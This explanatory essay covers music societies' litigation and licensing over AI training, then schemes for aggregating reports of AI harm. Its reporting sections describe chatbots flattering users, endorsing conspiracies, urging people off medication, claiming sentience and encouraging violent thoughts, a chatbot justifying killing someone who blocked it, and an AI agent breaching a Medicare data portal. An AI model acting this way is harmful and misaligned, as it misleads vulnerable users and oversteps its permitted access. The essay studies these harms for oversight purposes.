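In April 2013 the EU's General Court annulled the finding of coordination for almost all the societies that had challenged it, but left the rulings on the clauses in place. The Commission had relied mainly on the societies all behaving in the same way. The court said the Commission had not ruled out an innocent explanation, that each society needed a local partner to detect unlicensed use and act against it. A French society that licensed its songs in Poland without the Polish society's help would have had to build its own monitoring network there.

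In both Europe and the United States, the case for a monopoly depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. The Justice Department said in 2000 that cheaper tracking technology might eventually remove much of the need for collective licensing. This has only partly happened, since PRS still can't afford to find out what most pubs play.

### One regulated body or several competitors

A single society gives users one licence and one place to check what it covers. It also avoids duplicated work, such as two societies each paying an inspector to hear the same band in the same bar. The Supreme Court observed in the CBS case that monitoring takes a fairly large organisation and that having too many such organisations is inefficient.

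A single society, however, needs somebody to control its fees, and its members have no other society to join if it treats them badly. SGAE's members in Spain endured an unfair distribution system for years. The Justice Department's own failure to supervise ASCAP's payments led it to conclude that competition from BMI and SESAC would protect members better than regulation. That is plausible for a famous songwriter, whom every society wants, but less so for a little-known one, who may not be able to tell which society pays fairly.

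Competition for members can also hurt users. A society attracts songwriters by promising them more money, and the easiest way to keep that promise is to charge venues more. The American system therefore gives well-known songwriters a real choice, but a radio station faces the drawbacks of several monopolies. One licence with an outside check on its price seems better for bars and stations, provided that members can effectively challenge how the society divides the money.

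The choice is easier for a body that monitors AI, as long as it doesn't sell permission to use anything. A second monitoring body would not add another compulsory fee, unless a law made companies pay for each one. A person harmed by a chatbot can also send the same report to several organisations, whereas a songwriter can't assign the same exclusive right to two societies. If each organisation kept its reports to itself, none might have enough to notice a pattern that the combined reports would show. They could instead share one pool of reports, with safeguards for privacy, and compete in analysing it. Victims could then turn to another organisation if one ignored them, and nobody would have to collect the evidence again.

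## Music societies and the use of songs by AI companies

Songwriters now have much the same complaint about AI companies that they once had about cafés. The companies train models on songs without telling or paying the writers. Music societies have responded with lawsuits and new licences, which test their old methods directly on AI.

### Why inspectors can't hear training

A café plays music every evening, so an inspector who misses a song on Monday can come back on Friday. An AI developer, however, copies songs into its training data and trains the model in private, so there is no performance to hear. The finished model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can simply search for a song. Audio fingerprinting helps little because it recognises a particular recording, and a music generator produces new ones.

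Societies at least know which companies to watch, because only a small number train large music or language models. ASCAP, by contrast, faced an estimated 60,000 venues in 1914. A society can usually guess that a developer used some of its members' songs, but a court will want to know which ones.

### Asking ChatGPT for the chorus

GEMA, the German society, has more than 100,000 members. It began offering AI companies a licence in September 2024, but OpenAI was unwilling to take one, according to GEMA's *Europe’s first landmark ruling on AI*. GEMA sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors.

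GEMA gathered its evidence by asking ChatGPT short questions, such as what the chorus of a song was, and comparing the answers with the original lyrics. The lyrics were so long and complex that the court ruled out coincidence, Conventus Law reports. OpenAI argued that its models hold patterns learned from all the training data, not copies of particular texts. It also said that users were responsible for what their prompts produced, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

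In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely sided with GEMA. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, meaning that the models contained the lyrics in a form users could extract, and that this counted as copying. GEMA did not have to show where in the model a lyric was. EU law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works to analyse text and data, but the court held that this exception does not cover a copy that stays in the finished model. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) points out that the ruling still allows training that does not lead to memorisation. OpenAI has appealed.

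Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics and disagreed about whether its models contained copies, so the case did not test whether GEMA could expose secret training. But according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court found the comparison of lyrics and answers convincing even without knowing the specific training data. That finding would help a society whose opponent did not admit to training on its songs. Anyone repeating the comparison would have to switch off web search, because a chatbot can also copy a lyric from a page it has just found.

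### Six songs and 338 prompts

GEMA's second case concerned melodies. Suno, an American company, sells an AI model that generates finished songs from a written description. GEMA sued Suno in January 2025 over six compositions, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* reports that Suno had already admitted training on the songs but denied that it owed anything for them.

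GEMA's staff and lawyers gave the model each song's title, lyrics and style, but no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They repeated identical prompts and kept the outputs closest to the originals. PPC Land gives the number of prompts for each song. If those numbers reflect how often the model actually reproduces each song, the second column below shows how likely an investigator who tried fewer prompts would be to miss it.

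| Prompts GEMA used | Chance that 20 prompts would miss the song |
|---|---|
| 176 ("Atemlos durch die Nacht") | 89% |
| 124 ("Big in Japan") | 85% |
| 14 | 23% |
| 12 | 18% |
| 8 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.3% |

A model's failure to reproduce a song is therefore poor evidence that the developer didn't use it. The model may also have been trained on the song without memorising it, in which case no prompt will make it reproduce the song.

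Keeping the closest match from many attempts creates the opposite risk, that the resemblance is accidental. If one output in 1,000 happened to sound like a given song, the chance of at least one match would be about 0.4% with four prompts and 16% with 176. A society could measure how often accidental matches occur by running the same number of prompts for members' unreleased songs, which the model can't have been trained on. Suno's admission made the risk less serious in this case.

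On 31 July 2026 the Munich court again largely sided with GEMA. It held that the model had memorised the songs, and that Suno was responsible for the outputs because such simple prompts did not determine what the model produced. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) explains that Suno could not rely on the exception for text and data analysis, partly because it had got the recordings by bypassing YouTube's copy protection.

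Suno had trained the model in the United States, where "fair use" permits some copying without a licence. The court applied American law itself and rejected the defence. It reasoned that Suno's website had 2.21 million visitors in one month of 2024, so the harm to the market would be significant even if only one prompt in 176 produced a close copy. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the rate comes from people who typed in a song's own title and lyrics, which most visitors presumably do not do.

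German law lets a collecting society such as GEMA, unlike an individual songwriter, bring all its claims against one infringer in a single court, even if different courts would otherwise have to hear them. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), this is how GEMA could sue in Munich over training in America. GEMA still needed authority from its members, and composers and publishers signed supplementary agreements on AI uses between September 2024 and October 2025.

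Each additional song also took a lot of work. The judges had to decide whether each one qualified for copyright, so they listened to the tracks in court and read expert opinions from both sides. In the Roscoe's case, by contrast, ASCAP's investigator only had to write one more line in a notebook for each extra song. GEMA could not litigate its whole catalogue this way, so it depends on a few test cases to persuade companies to buy licences.

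The court ordered Suno to stop training on the six songs and to stop offering a model in Germany that contains them. Suno faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each future violation. It must also disclose how much it infringed and what it earned from this since July 2023, and it owes damages, though the court did not set an amount. The disclosure and damages orders cover only three of the songs and the chorus of a fourth. Eighteen months after suing, GEMA had won an injunction and €5,049.70 towards its pre-trial legal fees, but its songwriters did not yet know what they would receive. The judgment was not final, and Suno could appeal.

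### Disclosure and statistical tests

If a model doesn't reproduce a song, a society needs other evidence that the developer trained on it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data. This applies to models released since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025). A summary may show that a company scraped a video site, but a songwriter with three songs on that site still can't tell whether the company copied them. The summary's accuracy also depends on the developer's honesty.

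Statistical tests use a model's behaviour to estimate whether it was trained on a particular text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and tends to give higher probabilities to words in texts from its training data. But it also tends to give high probabilities to the words in clichés, which are common in love songs. In published trials on large language models, such tests have often done little better than guessing.

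Even a weak test might help a society, because the society can run it on thousands of songs. Suppose the test flags 12% of songs that the developer used and 5% of songs that it didn't, so that a flag on one song is only weak evidence. If GEMA tests 1,000 published songs and 1,000 unreleased songs by the same writers, and the developer used all the published ones, GEMA should get about 120 flags in the first group and 50 in the second. That gap is far too large to be luck. GEMA would have strong evidence that the developer used its catalogue, though it couldn't confidently say that any particular song was used.

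This works only if the two groups are otherwise alike. Published songs might get more flags because they are more polished, or because reviews quote them. The tester also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. Since copyright claims concern particular works, evidence about a whole catalogue would be more useful for seeking disclosure or negotiating a licence than for claiming damages.

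### What the licences offer

STIM, the Swedish society, launched a collective licence for AI music in September 2025. Its first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets people make covers and AI-generated compositions. Members have to opt in, and RouteNote reports that the first phase is a pilot with a limited number of works.

The licence requires outside software to work out which songs influenced each output. STIM's preferred supplier is another Swedish start-up, Sureel. In CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, STIM says the software can trace each output to the works behind it, making revenues "auditable in real time".

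An auditor would find it hard to check software that estimates how much each song influenced an AI model's output. Measuring a song's influence directly would require retraining the model without it and seeing how the output changes, which nobody can afford to do for every song. The software therefore has to estimate influence, and there is no playlist to compare the estimate with, so even defining an error rate is difficult. Most shares would also be tiny. Suppose an output earns $1 from a model trained on 100,000 songs, and the software gives half the credit to ten of them and divides the rest evenly. Each of the ten earns 5 cents, and each of the others earns about 0.0005 cents.

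Songfox has already agreed to pay, so Sureel's estimates only have to be good enough to divide the money reasonably. PRS similarly uses radio playlists to divide the fees from pubs. Sureel's estimates don't help against a company that refuses a licence and doesn't disclose its training data.

GEMA avoids the detection problem with PLAI, a set of licensed recordings that it launched a week before the Suno ruling. Its first customer, the German music transcription company Klangio, uses about 178,000 sound files, according to Music Business Worldwide. GEMA knows what Klangio trains on because it supplies the files. But it offers PLAI for tools whose outputs, unlike Suno's, don't compete with the original music.

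The RSL Collective, launched in September 2025, tries to do for websites what ASCAP did for songs. It works with Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that websites use to state their terms to crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically. A publisher can ask for a fee each time a crawler copies a page, or each time a model uses the page in an answer. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium were among the early supporters, but no major AI developer had agreed to pay at launch.

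Website owners can detect copying more easily than songwriters can, because their servers log every visit. But a crawler can be disguised as an ordinary reader, and the log doesn't show what the crawler's owner did with the page. A fee per answer would depend on the AI developer's own count of answers.

The clearest figure for money paid over training data comes from a class action that authors brought against Anthropic, the developer of Claude, over pirated copies of their books. In July 2026 a court approved a settlement of about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. The judge had held that the training was fair use but that downloading pirated books was not, so the settlement doesn't show what a licence to train on lawfully bought books would be worth.

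### Whether training needs a collective licence

The case for collective licensing is strongest for songwriters with small catalogues. If 100,000 songwriters each had to negotiate with ten developers, they would need a million contracts, while a society representing all of them would need only ten. A little-known songwriter who negotiates alone also has almost no bargaining power, because a developer can do without any one such songwriter's work.

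Large publishers need a society much less. Five publishers and ten developers could cover most hit songs with 50 contracts. Within three weeks of the Suno ruling, Suno announced a licensing deal with the German music company BMG. The timing suggests that GEMA's lawsuit may have improved BMG's bargaining position, though Suno and BMG could have been negotiating for some time. Direct deals also weaken the antitrust defence of a blanket licence. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that licence partly because there were too many music users to deal with one by one, but there are few enough AI developers to do so.

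Others argue that training needs no licence. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's highest court, gave an opinion on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over its Gemini chatbot. He found no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, so he advised the court not to answer the questions about training. But he added that the exception for text and data analysis generally allows training without payment, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to rule.

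Suno might lose even on this view, because the exception requires lawful access and lets copyright owners opt out. But opting out does little for someone whose work the developer doesn't need. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain, which no competition authority has found. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, warns in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision could push Europe towards paying for licences in a market that foreign multinationals dominate, without settling whether creators consent or how they share the money.

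Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a critique of the OpenAI ruling, argues that reproduced lyrics mostly show what users can extract with very specific prompts. It proposes requiring developers to install reasonable safeguards, such as filters, and holding users mainly responsible for what they extract. The criticism is stronger for 176 attempts at one song than for a plain request for a chorus. Filters would stop chatbots from reproducing lyrics, but they would also hide the kind of evidence GEMA used to prove memorisation, even if the lyrics were still in the model.

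Szpunar's opinion is more favourable to claims over what chatbots produce. He advised that a chatbot may infringe a publisher's rights when it retrieves an article and repeats its wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. If the court agrees and applies similar reasoning to lyrics, societies could lose most of their claim to fees for training but keep one for recognisable outputs. Outputs would be easier to monitor than training, because an inspector can question a chatbot as often as needed, much as earlier inspectors returned to the same café.

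## Gathering evidence from people affected by AI

GEMA could test ChatGPT because it knew which lyrics to ask for, but nobody can test for a fault they have never heard of. The first people to encounter such a fault are usually the system's users or the people it makes decisions about. If each of them sends in a short report, someone who reads all the reports may notice a problem that no single sender could. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) sets out how such a scheme could work.

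### From a report to a decision

A reporting scheme covers one AI system, such as ChatGPT or a particular bank's lending tool. The reports come from people affected by the system, who may include people who never use it, such as loan applicants or a chatbot user's family. An administrator collects the reports, analyses them together and acts on the result.

Suppose a shop's chatbot gives some customers the wrong refund deadline. A customer reports what the chatbot said, ideally with the date and a copy of the chat. The administrator adds this to the other reports and might find that most of them concern sale items and date from after an update in March. If the combined reports meet a condition it has set, the administrator asks the shop to correct the chatbot or passes the evidence to a lawyer.

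The condition concerns the system rather than any single complaint. Some customers would complain about even a faultless chatbot, so the administrator needs statistical tests to decide how many reports are too many.

What a reporting form should ask for depends on the harm. To find out whether a lending tool disadvantages one group, the administrator may need little more than each person's demographic details and their claim that the bank treated them unfairly, but it needs the conversation to find out why a chatbot gives dangerous advice. People are less likely to fill in a long form, though, and many would hesitate to send a stranger their private chats.

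American health agencies already run a scheme like this for vaccines, but Dai and colleagues know of no public one in mainstream use for AI. So evidence on how well one would work for AI has to come from partial examples.

### Who should collect the reports

The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the developer's product, or a body outside both.

| Administrator | Example | What it can see | What it can do |
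|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI collects reports about ChatGPT | Reports, conversations and the date of every update | Change the model or restore an older version |
| Client organisation | A hospital collects doctors' reports about an AI tool that drafts their notes | Reports, the drafts and the doctors' corrections | Change how its staff use the tool, and press the supplier to fix it |
| Outside body | A charity collects reports from a bank's loan applicants | Little beyond what people send | Publish its findings or support a lawsuit |

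The developer is best placed to find faults and is the only one that can repair the model, but it can also define the scheme too narrowly, ignore the results or keep them secret. An outside body has no reason to protect the developer, but it may not know that the model has changed.

An organization that uses an AI tool is well placed to collect reports of its faults when those faults also harm the organization. In a trial that Dai and colleagues describe, a hospital system gathered clinicians' comments on an AI note-taking tool and found types of error that could endanger patients. The hospital wanted accurate notes, and its doctors could compare each draft with the appointment they had just had. A bank whose lending tool refuses too many people from one group may not lose much from those refusals, and evidence of bias would expose it to lawsuits, so loan applicants need someone outside the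 bank to collect their reports.

Music societies are outside bodies too, but EU law requires broadcasters to give them usage records, and licence fees fund their monitoring. Outside bodies that monitor algorithms often depend on grants. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped couriers check whether Uber had underpaid them, no longer exists.

### Why incident databases do a different job

An incident database is a public collection of AI-related harms, usually drawn from news stories or outside submissions. The best known, the AI Incident Database, accepts submissions from the public. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), it logged incidents 1153 to 1253 between August and October 2025, or about one a day for all AI systems worldwide.

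The OECD runs a monitor that automatically searches news headlines and records what it finds as separate entries. *Claude AI's Hypothetical Endorsement of Harm Sparks Safety Concerns* (2026) records a conversation in which Anthropic's chatbot, answering a hypothetical question, justified killing a person who stood in its way. The exchange spread on social media and Elon Musk called it "troubling", but it harmed nobody. *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes* (2026) covers something Musk said in a legal deposition. *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) covers articles about multiple patients. Counting entries would give the hypothetical killing the same weight as a group of people who became ill.

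Lawmakers can use these collections to see what kinds of harm occur. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) classifies harms using a third database, AIAAIC, which held more than 1,500 incidents and issues based on an estimated 10,000 or more media, legal and research reports. That is about seven reports for each entry, so a typical harm in the database had already attracted a fair amount of attention, and the customer who gave up on a $20 refund would not appear in it.

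The databases also cover too many systems in too little detail to reveal a fault in a particular system. Dai and colleagues cite, as an example, an entry about police in New Orleans using facial recognition software that the city had banned. The entry documents police misconduct but doesn't record how often the software picks out the wrong person.

### Five days of flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. People posted examples online. Some were comic, but in others the chatbot endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

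OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through its checks. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at this stage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

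Those signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also started using to train the model. OpenAI thinks this probably made the flattery worse. A rating records whether someone liked an answer, and people may like an answer that praises their terrible idea. A developer that uses ratings both to train its model and to detect harm could train the model to cause harm that the ratings don't show.

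VentureBeat (2025) reported that the rollback followed widespread complaints. OpenAI says only that user feedback was among the signals it was watching that weekend, so it is hard to tell how much the public posts mattered. Dai and colleagues suspect that they mattered a good deal, because likes and reposts on Twitter served as a rough count of reports. Anyone on the site could see that thousands of people had noticed the same thing.

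This worked under unusually good conditions. The flattery began suddenly and affected almost everybody, a screenshot was enough to prove it, and OpenAI had an older version ready to restore. A fault that gives bad advice only to people with a rare illness would produce few posts, and most readers could not recognise it. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised more ways for users to give feedback. That is welcome, but the earlier feedback had favoured the flattering version.

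### The Human Line Project

At about the same time, Reddit users were describing relatives who, after weeks of talking to ChatGPT, had come to believe that they were prophets or had made great discoveries. Many of these cases began before the April update, so restoring the old model could not have solved the problem.

According to Patriquin's *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*, Etienne Brisson, from Quebec, launched a support group called the Human Line Project at the end of March, while a family member was in hospital after such a breakdown. The project also collects cases, and had 414 from 31 countries according to a BBC report republished by Hiru News in spring 2026. In many of them, the user moved from practical questions to personal or philosophical ones, and the chatbot claimed to be sentient, then urged the user towards a shared mission.

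The project is small. Michigan Public (2026) reported around 200 members in its support group in January, and The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports about 400. Its first employee was Allan Brooks, who had been through a delusional episode himself. The project funds itself and has to vet applicants because defenders of AI disrupted early meetings.

The 414 cases show that the problem exists in many countries, but not how common it is. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Only OpenAI could produce such an estimate, because it has the conversations.

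The project did give researchers material they could not easily have got elsewhere. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chats of 19 people, some of whom sent them through the project, which removed identifying details first. The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the researchers defined 28 features to look for and had an AI model label each message. They checked 560 of the labels by hand. The model agreed with the researchers moderately well, about as well as they agreed with one another.

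More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases and discouraged them in a sixth, according to the study's summary by SPIRALS, a Stanford research group. Conversations tended to run much longer after a message expressing romantic interest or friendship.

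Moore and colleagues chose only logs that showed delusions and had no comparison group of ordinary users. Their study therefore describes what happens in these episodes but does not establish how often they happen or whether the chatbot caused them. Unlike a list of 414 cases, it still gives developers something to test for.

Lawyers and officials acted before the study appeared. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms including delusions, addiction and suicide. Brooks was one of the plaintiffs. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards. OpenAI had announced some in August, including referrals to crisis hotlines. That was about three months after Rolling Stone magazine reported on the Reddit threads, whereas the flattering update had lasted less than a week.

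AI models show signs of improvement. 404 Media reports that researchers posed as a delusional user in chats with five models. A newer GPT model and Claude were the safest, while Grok and Gemini did worst. The safer models became more cautious as the chat went on. But people are still bringing claims about past conversations. In July 2026, Michael Lines sued OpenAI over weeks of chats that allegedly led him to believe he was Jesus and then to attempt suicide. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports that Lines needed six months before he was ready to read the logs.

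That delay is a problem for any reporting scheme. A person who believes a chatbot has revealed the truth to them won't report it for being misleading, at least until they recover. Early reports have to come from family and friends, who usually haven't seen the conversation. SPIRALS now invites anyone who has had a harmful experience with a chatbot to describe it and, if they wish, share the transcript. It also wants companies to give outside researchers anonymised data on harmful episodes, including borderline ones. Those data would show what the model wrote, which could be studied alongside relatives' accounts of effects such as a lost job or lack of sleep.

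### Tools that gather data instead of complaints

Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, gathered evidence about YouTube's recommendations through a browser extension called RegretsReporter. Volunteers could flag any video they regretted watching, and the extension recorded how they had reached it. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 volunteers sent 3,362 reports from 91 countries, or about nine reports for every 100 volunteers, even though they had installed a tool for the purpose.

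YouTube had recommended 71% of the flagged videos, but by its own account recommendations also drove about 70% of viewing time, so the 71% figure by itself is weak evidence against them. Mozilla's more informative finding was that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. The rate of regret was also 60% higher in countries where English is not the main language, which no individual viewer could have discovered. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything as a result.

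Mozilla then ran an experiment, published in 2022, in which 22,722 volunteers used an extension that added a button for rejecting a YouTube video. The extension randomly assigned volunteers to groups. For one group the button did nothing, and for the others it sent YouTube one of the site's own feedback signals, such as "Not interested". Mozilla then checked how many similar videos YouTube recommended afterward. "Not interested" prevented only 11% of the unwanted recommendations, and the most effective option, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43%. Users who suspected that the buttons barely worked were largely right. Because Mozilla had a group whose button did nothing for comparison, chance or a change in users' tastes was unlikely to explain the result.

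FairFare is a tool that helps drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft find out what share of the fare the company keeps. The share varies from trip to trip, so drivers can't judge it from a single trip. The tool's developers worked with a drivers' union in Colorado to collect records of more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months. Union organisers said the data helped them pass a Colorado law in 2024 that requires the companies to disclose more about fares and pay.

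The 45 drivers who shared their records with FairFare may not be typical, because they trusted a union enough to do so, and 1,700 trips by one driver are weaker evidence about other drivers than the total suggests. But drivers didn't have to notice a problem or fill in a form for each trip. FairFare recorded both good and bad trips, so it could calculate an average, which isn't possible from complaints alone.

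Dai and colleagues consider both projects narrower than full aggregated reporting because each measured only what its designers had chosen in advance. FairFare would not have revealed that the app was sending drivers down dangerous roads. Complaints are better for finding unexpected problems, while data like these are better for measuring suspected ones, so a monitoring body would probably need both.

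### Complaints one at a time

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau runs a public database of complaints about banks and other lenders. The bureau sends each complaint to the company, which has to respond. This helps the person who complained, but it may not change the practice behind the complaint.

Suppose a bank wrongly charges 100,000 customers $35 each, and 2% of them complain. If the bank refunds all 2,000, it gives back $70,000 and keeps $3.43 million. Every case in the complaints database has been resolved satisfactorily, but the bank still has a strong financial incentive to continue the wrongful charges.

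Dai and colleagues say that, as far as they know, patterns in the database have never led to enforcement or new laws. This may understate the database's influence, since the bureau also uses complaints to decide which companies to examine. But they are right that the data could support more. Academic researchers have found troubling patterns in the complaints, for example that people in poorer areas were less likely to get money back. An AI developer's help desk has the same weakness if it corrects each wrong answer for the customer who noticed it but never looks for patterns across the errors.

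### Protecting the people who report

In aviation, the person who knows about a dangerous mistake is often the one who made it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

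The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to pass on such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before adding them to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, can't use a report to punish its sender unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The regulator also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, which gives people a reason to report their own mistakes.

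The system has collected more than two million reports. Reporting is voluntary, so the reports can't show how common a problem is, but one competent pilot's detailed account may be enough to get a confusing chart redrawn.

Most chatbot users don't fear punishment for reporting a bad answer, though they may fear embarrassment. Professionals have more to lose. A doctor who signed a faulty AI-written note might worry about a malpractice suit, and an engineer who saw an AI agent break into another organisation's computers might worry about their job. These professionals would be among a monitoring body's best witnesses. Only a government can promise not to penalise them, though a charity could promise to keep their names secret.

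### The official channels

In June 2025 an expert group commissioned by California's governor recommended a system for reporting harm from AI after its release, reasoning that even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent every bad outcome (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). California passed SB 53, a law on advanced AI, that September. The EU's AI Act has its own reporting channels.

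| Channel | Who can or must report | What they report | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models must; anyone may | "Critical safety incidents" | 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that supply high-risk systems must | "Serious incidents" | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone may | Suspected breaches of the Act | 2 August 2026 |

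California's Office of Emergency Services receives the SB 53 reports. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

Anyone can use the channel, but few people will ever have a qualifying incident to report. Critical safety incidents include death or injury after someone steals a model or a developer loses control of it, a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The channel therefore suits sudden disasters but largely leaves out dispersed harms. If a chatbot's bad medical advice contributed to 60 deaths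 in 60 cities, no single incident would reach the threshold.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers more ordinary harm. A serious incident can be one death, serious harm to one person's health, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. The supplier normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, ten if someone has died, and two if it is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure. Tools that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so a biased one could fall under this rule.

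But the supplier has to know about the bias before it can report it. It may find out only if somebody compares refusal rates, and the reporting duty gives it little reason to look. The EU has also moved to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as lending and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 would cover little until then. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because many people use it, though a separate article requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

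Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, a person who has grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. Being harmed by a chatbot is not enough on its own. Authorities must take complaints into account in their supervision, but the article doesn't require them to combine complaints about the same system or publish what they find. If they handle each complaint separately, the complaints could become just another consumer complaint database.

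### Harms that nobody can report

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

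Patients had no sign at the time that an agent had been in the portal. Their appointments went ahead, and nobody told them. A public reporting form would have received no reports, however well designed it was and however many Australians were willing to use it, because the evidence was in computer logs that patients could not see. California's channel would probably not have required a report either, since nobody died or was injured.

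A tenant whom a chatbot falsely accuses of fraud is unlikely to report it. Music societies send inspectors to find unreported performances. The equivalent for AI would be access to developers' logs, or a law requiring developers to notify the people and governments affected.

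## Telling a pattern of harm from scattered reports

Even a faultless chatbot would attract some complaints, so whoever collects the reports has to estimate the base rate, the number that would have arrived if the system had done no harm. When harm is rare, a small error in that estimate can hide it.

### Why a count is not enough

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and a fault harms one in 100,000 of them, or 12,000 people. If 1% of those people report it, the administrator of the reporting scheme receives 120 true reports. If one user in a million also reports a harm that the chatbot did not cause, the administrator receives another 1,200 false reports and can't tell which of the 1,320 are true.

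If the administrator knows that a harmless chatbot would attract 1,200 reports on average, 1,320 is strong evidence of a fault. Chance would make the count vary with a standard deviation of about 35 (the square root of 1,200), and the excess of 120 is about 3.5 times that. But if the true base rate is 10% higher, at 1.1 false reports per million users instead of 1, a harmless chatbot would also attract 1,320 reports on average.

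More reports would not solve the problem. With ten times as many of both kinds, the excess would be about 11 standard deviations, but a 10% error would still explain all of it.

Sorting the reports helps more, though it is hard to know which way to sort them. Suppose all 120 true reports concern wrong doses of medicine, and only one false report in 100 does. The administrator then has 132 reports about doses when it would expect 12, and no plausible error in the base rate explains the difference.

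### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of users

Three of the researchers who proposed aggregated individual reporting had earlier developed a test that groups reports by who sent them. The test, described in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system affects. If women under 35 make up 20% of a bank's loan applicants and send 40% of the reports, the ratio of the two shares is 2. The administrator chooses a ratio, β, above which it would be concerned, and tests whether the true ratio exceeds β.

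The administrator no longer needs to know how many false reports to expect. If every group sends them at the same rate, they push all the ratios towards 1, which can hide a difference between groups but can't create one. The administrator does need to know each group's share of applicants.

The groups can be based on something other than age, sex or race. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, which could reveal a manufacturing fault. The administrator of a chatbot scheme could similarly group conversations by model version. The test misses any harm that falls equally on every group, so grouping users by age would probably not have exposed the flattery in GPT-4o, which affected almost everybody, but grouping conversations by version might have.

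### Testing after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and the administrator wants to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test limits the chance of a false alarm to its stated rate only if it is run once. An administrator who repeats it after every report risks a false alarm each time, and will eventually have one even if nothing is wrong.

Dai and colleagues avoid this with a test based on betting. For each group, the analyst starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. The odds are fair if the group's share of reports is exactly β times its share of the population, and unfavourable if it is lower. The analyst can expect to make money only if the share is higher. After each report,

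new fortune = old fortune × (1 + λ(*x* − βμ₀)).

Here *x* is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't, μ₀ is the group's share of the population, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. The method adjusts λ as reports come in, raising it when the group's share of reports has been higher than μ₀.

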